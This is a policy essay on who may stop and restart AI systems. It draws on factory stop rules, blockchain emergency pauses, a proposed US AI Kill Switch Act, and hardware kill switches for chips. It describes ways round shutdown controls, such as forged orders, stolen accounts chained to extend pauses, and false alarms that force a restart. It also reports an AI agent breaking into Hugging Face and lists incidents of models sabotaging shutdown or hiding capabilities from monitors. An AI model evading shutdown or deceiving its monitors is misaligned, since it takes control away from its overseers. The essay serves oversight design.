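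Designers can require both an old and a new signature on each stop command, so that an attacker has to break both methods to forge one. But a fault in either check then blocks a genuine stop. If either signature is enough, a genuine stop can still get through when one check fails, but an attacker only has to break one method. For an AI service with a fast connection and well-tested software, I would require both. For a receiver that nobody can update, the owner may do better to limit which commands the old signature can authorize, such as allowing a ten-minute pause but not an erase.

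## Letting anyone stop a system but few restart it

Stopping a system should take little authority, and restarting it should take more, if a wrongful stop is cheap and easy to undo and a missed stop is expensive and hard to undo. Suppose an AI service loses $5,000 for every hour it is down, and running it while it is dangerous would cost $10 million. A two-hour review before a restart costs $10,000, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of restarting the service while it is still dangerous by more than 0.1 percentage points. The same review before a stop would leave a dangerous system running for two hours.

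### Factory rules

Toyota's assembly lines are the usual example of a system that any worker can stop. A worker who sees a threat to quality may stop the line by pulling a cord, according to Toyota UK's *Andon*. But according to Lean Blog (2026), a site about manufacturing management, the pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light while the line usually keeps moving. The line stops at the next fixed position unless somebody solves the problem first. Toyota UK adds that a second pull restarts the line after a stop.

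At Toyota, restarting is therefore about as easy as stopping, and colleagues get a chance to prevent the stop altogether. The brief delay this requires is acceptable when a door is badly fitted, but not when a machine has caught someone's sleeve.

Permission to stop also achieves little if people are afraid to use it. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice at Ford. Both companies had a cord, so the difference probably came from how managers treated workers who pulled it. Many construction and energy companies give workers a similar right, called stop-work authority, to halt a job that looks dangerous until a supervisor has dealt with the hazard.

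The rules for emergency-stop buttons are stricter about restarting a machine than about stopping it. ISO requires a manual reset that doesn't itself start the machine, and instructions that include an inspection before the reset. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says people may reset the stop only at the button that triggered it, after removing the hazard, so a supervisor can't clear it from a distant control room. But the standard doesn't reserve the restart for senior staff, and according to the switch manufacturer IDEC, it discourages buttons that need a key to release them.

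American lockout rules give control of a machine's restart to the worker who locked it off. Before repairing a machine, a worker cuts off its power and fits a lock to keep it off, and normally only that worker may remove the lock. If three workers have each fitted one, the machine stays off until all three have removed theirs. When a worker is unavailable, the employer can remove the lock under a documented procedure. According to an official letter reproduced by J. J. Keller, the employer must at least check that the worker has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal when they return to work.

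A junior mechanic can keep a plant manager from restarting a machine, because the mechanic may have a hand inside it. Restart authority should go to the people who know whether the danger has passed, even when they are not the most senior.

### Emergency pauses on blockchains

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds digital money and moves it according to fixed rules. Someone who finds a flaw in the rules may be able to empty the contract within minutes, so many contracts include an emergency pause. People who hold the project's tokens often vote on larger decisions.

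Elem and Talmon's *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) covers 705 incidents since 2016. Emergency mechanisms could have applied in 601 of them and were used in 130. In 52 cases with verified timings, small groups of key holders contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes, while committees took 60 to 90 minutes and votes took days or weeks. Committees succeeded more often than key holders, 54% against 38%, but handled only nine of the cases. Narrow interventions, such as freezing one account, worked about as well as broad ones.

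Lido is a service that pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to earn rewards. It has used several levels of authority. The table shows its rules in 2025, when its emergency pause was called GateSeal.

| Action | Who could take it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halt new deposits | Any one guardian | Deposits only |
| Pause withdrawals | Three of six committee members | 11 days, one use |
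| Extend that pause indefinitely | Five of the same six | Only during a dispute that could block votes from taking effect |
| End the pause early | A vote of token holders | The vote alone took five days |

The guardians watch for attempts to divert new deposits. Lido lets any one of them stop deposits so that a single honest guardian can protect customers even if the others collude. According to Lido's *LIP-28*, extending the pause indefinitely needs more approvals than the first pause because the extension lasts longer and is less urgent.

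Each GateSeal expired within a year, so token holders had to keep voting for replacements. In 2026 Lido developed a permanent successor, described in Lido's *CircuitBreaker*. It lets a committee pause a contract for 21 days but not resume it. After one use, the committee loses its power over that contract until a full vote restores it. Under the initial settings, each committee must also signal at least once a year that it is still active, or it loses its authority.

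Lido's 21 days allow for two five-day votes, in case too few people take part in the first, then a mandatory four-day delay and a week for analysis. Nobody triggered GateSeal in its first three years, so the evidence that this kind of pause works comes mainly from drills. In one drill, the committee received a warning about a supposed flaw, and Lido reported that every member responded.

Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argued that a mistaken pause would do limited harm because it would stop only withdrawals, and only for a while. That argument was more convincing when the pause lasted six days. Customers who need their money will mind a three-week pause much more, and ending it early would normally take at least nine days because of the vote and the mandatory delay.

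MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. Anyone could help trigger its shutdown, without a committee's approval, by depositing the project's MKR tokens, which the system then destroyed. The shutdown originally required 50,000 tokens, according to the guide *Emergency Shutdown*, and later 150,000.

*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* (2022) calculates whether an attacker could profit by betting against MKR and then shutting the system down. At $1,500 a token, the deposit needed to trigger a shutdown would cost $225 million. The attacker could borrow and sell another 110,000 MKR, then buy them back at $75 each after the crash. That would gain about $157 million, leaving an overall loss of about $68 million. Under the original threshold, the same attack would have earned a profit of about $82 million.

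But a deposit this large also deters honest people. Someone who found a fatal flaw would do better selling their tokens than destroying them, while a hostile government might not care about the cost. The 2022 analysis suggested that the project consider disabling the shutdown. As part of a move to a new token, a May 2025 proposal from Sky (2025) disabled it by setting the required deposit to infinity. A refundable deposit would have been fairer, because callers would lose their money only if reviewers found that they had no good reason for the stop.

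It can be dangerous for the right to pause to expire. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, let its team pause each pool of money only for a fixed period after launch, to assure users that nobody would keep permanent control. When someone attacked the exchange in November 2025, the team could pause newer pools, but the period for some older ones had ended and the attack on them succeeded. Lido's yearly signal is a better arrangement because only inactive committees lose the power to pause.

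### The Parity wallets

In November 2017 a stranger used a stop that had none of these limits. Parity Technologies made digital wallets that required several owners to approve each payment. OpenZeppelin explains that each wallet was a small program that passed nearly every instruction to one shared program, called a library.

Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017) explains that Parity had adapted the library from an ordinary wallet, so it still had functions for claiming ownership and destroying the wallet. Nobody had claimed the library until 6 November, when a user called devops199 did so and then destroyed it. This froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, worth about $170 million at the price a week later.

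In a GitHub post titled *anyone can kill your contract*, the user wrote, "I accidentally killed it." The founder of a company with about $1 million in a frozen wallet thought it was deliberate. Requiring several owners' approval didn't protect the wallets, because the user disabled a component they all shared. A contributor had warned Parity about the flaw in August, but the company regarded the proposed fix as a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update.

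Restoring the library required a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules, as a researcher told Fortune (2017). In April 2018 a Parity employee, Afri Schoedon, proposed one in *EIP-999*. Bitcoinist reported 330 votes against, 300 in favour and nine with no preference. Parity then said it had no intention of splitting Ethereum to recover the money, according to Brave New Coin. The study *CLUE* (2020) still classed the ether as permanently locked.

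Consensys' *Ethereum Evolved* describes a later upgrade that generally stops the self-destruct command from deleting the code of existing contracts. This removes the danger of another incident like Parity but doesn't help the owners of the frozen wallets.

### What makes an open stop right safe

If enough people hold a stop, somebody will almost certainly misuse it. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the stop or losing control of it. With five holders, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 0.5%. With 5,000 it is above 99%. An open stop right therefore has to limit the damage from wrongful stops, because it can't prevent them all. The most that one holder can cost the system in a given period is roughly:

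**Worst case = number of stops × hours per stop × cost per hour**

Each condition for an open stop right reduces part of this total or makes misuse less likely:

- **A limit on repeat stops** caps the first term. If a customer's AI agents earn $2,000 an hour, an employee who can pause them once a month for an hour can do $2,000 of damage. Without the limit, the employee could keep renewing the pause all month, at a cost of $1.44 million.
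- **Quick review and automatic expiry** cap the hours. The Parity freeze had no end, so even one stop was too many.
- **Limited scope and a safe stopped state** keep the hourly cost down. Passengers should be able to stop their own robotaxi, for example, but not a fleet that might halt on flyovers.
- **A named or bonded caller** has a reason to be careful. An employer can discipline an employee who stops a system maliciously, whereas a refundable deposit works better for strangers. Honest mistakes should go unpunished, or people will be too afraid to use the stop.

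These limits apply to each holder, so an attacker who breaks into the login system could use everyone's stop at once. The system also needs a limit on total stops, after which a second person has to approve the next one.

### A pause that ends too soon

Automatic expiry protects users when a reviewer never responds, but it can also restart a system that is still dangerous. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous when the pause ends, the expected harm from restarting it is *p* × *L*, where *L* is the harm a dangerous system would do. The expected harm from keeping it stopped until someone can review it is (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *C* is the harm from the extra wait if the system is safe.

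With the earlier figures of $10 million for *L* and $10,000 for *C*, an automatic restart makes sense only if *p* is below about 0.1%. If one alarm in a hundred is real, restarting without a review has an expected cost of $100,000, compared with $9,900 for staying paused. But if the agent could do at most $50,000 of damage, perhaps because it can only edit one customer's spreadsheets, the expected cost of restarting falls to $500 and the pause should expire.

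Expiry therefore suits narrow stops where little can go wrong. After a more serious alarm, the system should stay stopped when the pause expires, and a more senior reviewer should decide whether to restart it. Otherwise, someone who wanted a dangerous agent running again could flood the reviewers with false alarms until time ran out. A provider could also let the agent resume with fewer powers, such as reading files but not sending messages, as long as those powers are safe even if the alarm was real.

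Leaving a system stopped is also risky, because the people who control the restart can turn a short pause into a long shutdown by doing nothing. Fable 5 took hours to withdraw and 19 days to restore. Lido has a separate committee that can lift a pause if its other bodies are deadlocked. An AI provider could similarly name someone outside the original dispute who must decide on the restart by a fixed time and give reasons.

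### Who should stop and restart AI agents

A company that runs AI agents for many customers could use rules like these:

| What stops | Who may pause it | Who may resume it | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its user, any employee working with it, or an automated monitor | The user after a minor fault, or the provider's reviewer after a safety alarm | It resumes after a minor fault, but stays paused after a safety alarm |
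| One customer's agents | The customer's administrator, or any on-call engineer at the provider | Whichever side paused them, after checking the cause | A more senior person on that side decides |
| The whole model | One on-call engineer for 15 minutes, or two until a review | Three of five named people, including one from outside the product team | It resumes after a single engineer's 15 minutes, but otherwise stays stopped while the chief executive decides |

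The 15-minute pause lets one engineer act immediately but not shut the service down for a day. If 20 engineers each have one such pause, an intruder who steals all their accounts could use them one after another to stop the model for five hours. The provider could reduce this to half an hour by requiring a second approval after the second pause in a day. But if another engineer can't reliably respond within 15 minutes, the model may restart while it is still dangerous, so the provider should base the length of the pause on response times in drills held at night and on holidays.

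A provider and its customer should each be able to place their own hold on the customer's agents, just as each worker servicing a machine puts their own lock on it. A hospital might pause its agents because they are cancelling the wrong appointments, while the provider pauses them because it suspects an intruder. The provider may not know whether the appointments are fixed, and the hospital can't see whether the intruder has gone, so the agents should stay paused until both have released their holds.

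If the engineer who placed the provider's hold has gone home, a colleague should try to reach them before releasing it, because the engineer may have seen something that isn't in the incident log. The colleague should also check the evidence independently and make sure the engineer knows about the release before their next shift.

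## Laws that say who may order an AI shutdown

American law has no procedure for the government to order an AI shutdown, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. In his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

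### Which companies and which incidents

Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company that offers such a system to others is covered if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds for the bill as introduced.

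The revenue test may leave new models uncovered. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, the act would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest, even though people know least about a model in its first months. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, the test would not cause this delay. CISA, which is part of the department, would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and yearly after that, so it could settle the question.

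The Secretary could issue an order only after one of four kinds of "covered incident":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

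The fourth kind is very broad. A travel-booking program that keeps choosing the cheapest flight when its operator wanted the fastest is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The draft gives more serious examples, such as a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them, so a Secretary who wanted a reason to act could probably find one in most weeks.

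Neither of the two events the sponsors cite fits the definition well. The June order followed a jailbreak that researchers had found and reported. Nobody had died, and the model had done what its user asked. The July break-in began during a security test, and the draft excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that red-teaming, as the draft defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. That argument is reasonable, but lawyers would have to debate it while the agents were still loose. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may explain the poor fit.

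The bill's emergency power would require the Secretary to find that an incident "has occurred". A credible warning would not be enough unless the system had already done something on the list. This is narrower than the description given by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill. He said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That may be enough time for a careful investigation, but if the department depends on the report, its order could come two weeks too late.

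### The order and the appeal

An order would go through five steps:

1. **Finding.** The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. **Order.** The Secretary tells the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. **Compliance.** As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies operators and users as far as it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
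4. **Audit.** The department checks this through an inspection, the system's own data or another forensic review.
5. **Report.** The Secretary tells Congress what the finding was, what the order required and which company received it. The draft sets no deadline for this.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

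Counting silence as a refusal helps the company by preventing the department from keeping the dispute open indefinitely. But it also lets the department keep a model offline for a week without giving any reason for rejecting the appeal. The court has no deadline. It ruled on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic more than six months after the blacklisting began. A shutdown that long could ruin a company even if the court eventually ruled in its favour.

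A company that breaks the act's ordinary requirements, for example by having no way to shut its model down, could be fined up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order, or failing to notify users about one, could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing either fine. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger fine is roughly 15 times that. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, the larger fine is a little over a third of its daily revenue. The largest developers could afford to disobey for a while, which may be why the draft also lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

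### Openings for misuse

The Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their approval, which is a much weaker safeguard than requiring it. In k-of-n terms, the Secretary holds the only key. Requiring all three to agree would protect against one official's mistake, but not against political pressure from the president, because they all serve the same one.

The draft sets no expiry date for shutdown orders and no procedure for restarting a model. A company might fix the fault, pass the audit and still have to wait, because nobody has a duty to decide whether it can resume. Letting orders expire automatically would be as risky as it is after a provider's own safety alarm. Each order could instead state what the company must prove before restarting the model and set a date for an outside official to rule on that proof.

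An order can also target individual people. A company must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the provider's terms of service. The Secretary can use this power in an emergency order, so after a real incident an official could include the account of a journalist or a political opponent. The provider could appeal, but the draft gives the account holder no right to do so.

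Proportionality is a useful safeguard, but the draft measures it only against the incident. When CISA writes the general rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving work to an earlier version. The section on emergency orders includes neither duty, although that is where a hospital or power company would most need those protections.

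These faults are serious, but most would be easy to correct. Even without corrections, the bill has more safeguards than the June order, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no detailed reasons. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's view that Washington has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for using it. H.R. 9917 might not fix this, because it has no provision making it the only route to a shutdown. If export controls remained available, an administration that disliked the appeal and reporting rules could avoid them by having the Commerce Department send another letter. For the bill to be an effective restraint, Congress would have to close that route or at least attach the same safeguards to it.

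### How to tell a real order from a forged one

The draft also doesn't explain how a company would verify that an order came from the Secretary. Hackers exploited a similar weakness in 2021, when Apple and Meta gave them customer data in response to forged emergency police requests, Bloomberg reported in 2022. A forged shutdown order sent on a Friday evening with a short deadline and a threatened penalty of $20 million a day might well work too.

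The United States already has a procedure for checking requests to shut down mobile phone networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels without warning the carriers or the public, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303, the next year. State homeland security advisers, people they designate and the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre can request a shutdown. The request goes to a national coordinating centre for communications, which asks a prepared set of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary. The centre then notifies the carriers in the area. When the danger has passed, the requester goes through a similar process to restore service.

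Unlike H.R. 9917, SOP 303 provides a body that authenticates requests and a way to reverse a shutdown. Its questions are especially valuable because they test the reason for a request, which authentication alone doesn't. But the procedure can't stop owners from switching off their own equipment. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, switched off its underground phone equipment to hamper a protest against a police shooting.

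That shutdown led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, to request the text of SOP 303 in 2012. The department first replied that it could find no such records. After EPIC appealed and sued, the department located the document and released a mostly blacked-out version. It argued that anyone who knew the verification methods could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown or a restart. A district judge ordered disclosure in 2013, but the appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in 2015 because it accepted that publication could endanger lives. It sent the case back to determine whether the department could release more of the text. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in 2016.

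The department's argument implies that SOP 303's security depends at least partly on keeping the method secret. Secrecy would work poorly for AI shutdowns, because several companies and many officials would have to know the method and one leak could expose it. With digital signatures, the department could publish the whole procedure and keep only its private key secret. Each company could also register two contacts and phone a permanently staffed CISA desk before obeying an order. A ten-minute call would delay a genuine shutdown by that long, which H.R. 9917 probably allows because it requires action "as soon as practicable". An explicit exemption from fines during the check would remove any doubt.

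Publishing the method would also let outsiders judge the questions. The public still can't tell whether the questions in SOP 303 would stop an official who wanted to silence a protest.

### Rival proposals in America and Britain

Other politicians want to require a kill switch without giving the government control of it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul said that an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software,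 and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed instead that a bipartisan committee study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

Paul's concern about scope is easier to address than his call for more study, because thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would exempt a small maker of prescription software. They might not exempt a large service built on someone else's model.

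| Measure | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Require a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| Kennedy's bill, apparently S. 5417 | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September |
| Representative Tom Kean's bill | Require developers to install an emergency kill switch | Introduced on 24 September |
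| California's executive order | Speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch | Issued by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September |
| British proposal | Create an AI kill switch | Rejected by the government, as reported on 14 September |

Kean, a New Jersey Republican, gave his House bill the same name as Kennedy's, according to Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues list both S. 5417 and the California order among recent kill-switch proposals. An executive order directs a state's own agencies, so California would probably need a statute to impose a shutdown duty on developers.

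Leaving shutdown decisions to companies avoids giving one official a new power, but, as Vermeer warned, companies have little incentive to shut down their own systems. It also protects them from the government less than it seems to. In June, Anthropic alone controlled access to Fable 5, but it still had to withdraw the model when the government ordered it to.

Letting every state order shutdowns would make a wrongful order more likely. If the 50 states and the federal government each had a 1% chance per year of wrongly ordering a shutdown, the chance of at least one wrongful order would be about 40% a year. Lieu uses a similar argument to win over the industry, asking whether companies would rather deal with the federal government or 50 states. But he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. As introduced, the FRONTIER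 Act, a rival House bill on AI oversight, would bar states from adding obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

The British government seems to have rejected a national kill switch partly because it would not reach foreign systems. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that a British switch would leave the country exposed to systems built in the United States. That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch against a dangerous foreign model, but a weaker reason to do without one, since Britain could still stop a malfunctioning system in a British data centre.

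None of the American bills looks close to becoming law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in mid-September expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Lieu gained influence when House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. He wants to pass H.R. 9917 before the current Congress ends in early January, because otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

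### Would a mandated switch make things worse?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a government power to block dangerous models if it comes with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. H.R. 9917 meets neither condition. No independent expert has to confirm the Secretary's finding, and the main protection against favouritism is a court case that could take months. The second condition matters in practice because there has already been a court fight over whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic.

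Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question well. But it lists many possible targets for a shutdown, from one user's access to the whole model, and its definition of loss of control leaves almost completely open when a shutdown would be justified. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but people who support having a switch can still disagree about who should use it, what it should shut off and when.

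The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises a more radical objection. It opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, so its operators can't log in to stop it. The scenario is a fair warning against a switch that relies on the same logins as the system it controls, but it doesn't show that requiring a switch would cause the disaster, since operators without one would be just as helpless.

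The claim is more convincing if the attacker targets the switch itself. An intruder who could use it might shut down the AI that a hospital or security team depends on, much as one stolen account was enough to wipe Stryker's devices. But providers can already withdraw their models, as Anthropic did within hours, so much of this danger exists without a law. H.R. 9917 would add to it mainly by introducing government orders that an impostor could forge and by pushing companies to build controls faster than they can secure them. Its rules are due 90 days after enactment, while CISA would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before seeing the government's advice on doing so safely. Reversing the two deadlines would be a simple improvement.

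The bill would also miss some of the systems people might most want to stop. Lieu has said that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). He called them a difficult problem because a developer can't fix the copies once they are on the internet. Someone planning an attack could choose such a model because no order to its developer would stop it.

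## Built-in kill switches and the argument against encryption backdoors

Stopping copies of an AI model that its developer no longer controls would require a switch built into the model's software or the chips that run it. Security researchers have argued against a similar idea since the 1990s, when the US government first sought a built-in way to read encrypted messages. They call the idea exceptional access, meaning that a third party, usually a government, can enter or control a system that its owner has secured, by a route built in for that purpose.

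### The Clipper chip and "Keys Under Doormats"

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed to identify the right key, and a 16-bit checksum protected that field. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a caller could try random fields until one passed the checksum. With only 65,536 possible checksums, this took less than an hour, and investigators could not decrypt the resulting call. The government eventually abandoned Clipper.

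When officials renewed their demands two decades later, Blaze and 14 colleagues replied. They included Ross Anderson, who had warned about smart meters, and Steven Bellovin, the historian of nuclear weapon locks. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, made three main objections:

- **Complexity.** An access feature interacts with the rest of the system, and each interaction may hide a flaw. Investigators also want to use the feature secretly, which makes it harder to test. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.
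- **Concentrated targets.** Somebody has to keep the keys, and a thief who steals them can read whatever the police could.
- **Jurisdiction.** If one government can demand access, so can every other government where the product is sold. No technical design can admit only the governments that users trust.

Abelson and colleagues also objected that exceptional access would undo forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key after use so that someone who later steals a key can't read old messages.

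### What carries over to AI

The forward-secrecy objection doesn't apply to a kill switch, because stopping a system reveals no messages. A stolen decryption key can expose years of correspondence, which can't be made secret again. A wiretap can also go unnoticed for months, while customers notice an outage within minutes and the provider can often restore service.

But customers notice a stop only when someone uses the key, which may be long after the theft. A hostile state could keep a stolen key for years and use it on the first day of a war, when it wouldn't mind being noticed.

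How far the other objections apply depends on where the model runs.

| | Model hosted by its provider | Copy on a customer's machines | Switch in the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added complexity | Little, because the provider can already end access | A new channel into the customer's system | New circuits that nobody can patch after manufacture |
| Main target | The provider's existing administrator accounts | The supplier's new stop key | The key that controls a whole generation of chips |
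| Governments that could demand a stop | Any with power over the provider | Any with power over the supplier | Any with power over the keyholder |

Abelson and colleagues defended encryption whose makers had deliberately given up the ability to read users' messages. A company that hosts an AI model can still shut it off, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 within hours. Requiring such a company to have a shutdown procedure therefore adds little for an attacker to exploit. Giving the government a direct connection to the company's servers would add much more.

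All three objections apply to a copy on a customer's machines. Anthropic has no channel for stopping the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so a remote stop would require a new way into them. It would also fail against the people it was most needed for, because someone who downloads an open-weight model to plan an attack can delete the code that checks for a stop command. An honest hospital would leave that code in and bear the risk of a wrongful stop.

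The jurisdiction objection applies in every case, but a hosting provider can weaken it by cutting off one country's users while still serving the rest, which a single key for every chip would not allow.

### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chips run much of the world's advanced AI. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator met with the company about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and a remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

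The tracking part of this claim may come from Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist. That spring he told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster was planning a bill aimed at tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The second aim suggests he didn't think existing chips already had such a lock.

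Nvidia denied that its GPUs have backdoors or kill switches. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the reply to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published it in English and Chinese. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw, a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It accepts tools like a phone's remote erase because they are optional and the user controls them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

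The car comparison is apt. Texas Auto Center had roughly that arrangement with its customers, and police accused a laid-off worker of abusing it. Nvidia's Clipper chip example is less convincing. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's access rather than letting strangers listen to calls, so the equivalent flaw in a kill switch would be a failure to shut down. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, though that doesn't make its technical objections wrong.

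### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, adopted Foster's idea of tracking chips but not his proposed lock. The bill would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting illegal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company attestations and location signals.

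A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a question and timing its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A slow network could therefore make an honest data centre look suspicious, while a smuggler would need to copy the chip's signing key to fake a nearby location.

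In either case the chip keeps running. A location check can give officials a reason to act, but it includes no command that an attacker could forge. Inspections work similarly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that Nvidia had stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed was keeping some boxes from them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Ending sales did not switch off the chips Megaspeed already had.

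The bill leaves more room for a kill switch than its supporters' assurances might suggest. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* described a draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman offered for the annual defence bill in June, is weaker than a ban. It provides only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch". It also requires the department to study further ways of preventing unauthorised use, and lets it require some of them later. A future secretary could argue that licensed chips qualify, though the department would have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks.

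Huizenga's text exempts chips in the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Nvidia's warnings about game consoles and hospital scanners therefore have little bearing on this bill, although they would matter for a broader mandate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Supporters then tried to attach the act to the defence bill. On 18 November, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reported that it was still under negotiation, with the final text due in December.

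The industry's position on tracking has also shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, according to Newsroom America, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This requirement goes further than the optional, user-controlled software that the company defended in 2025, but it is still a location check and not a kill switch.

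### A chip that needs a licence to run

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing but can't stop anyone from using it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", which would work as follows:

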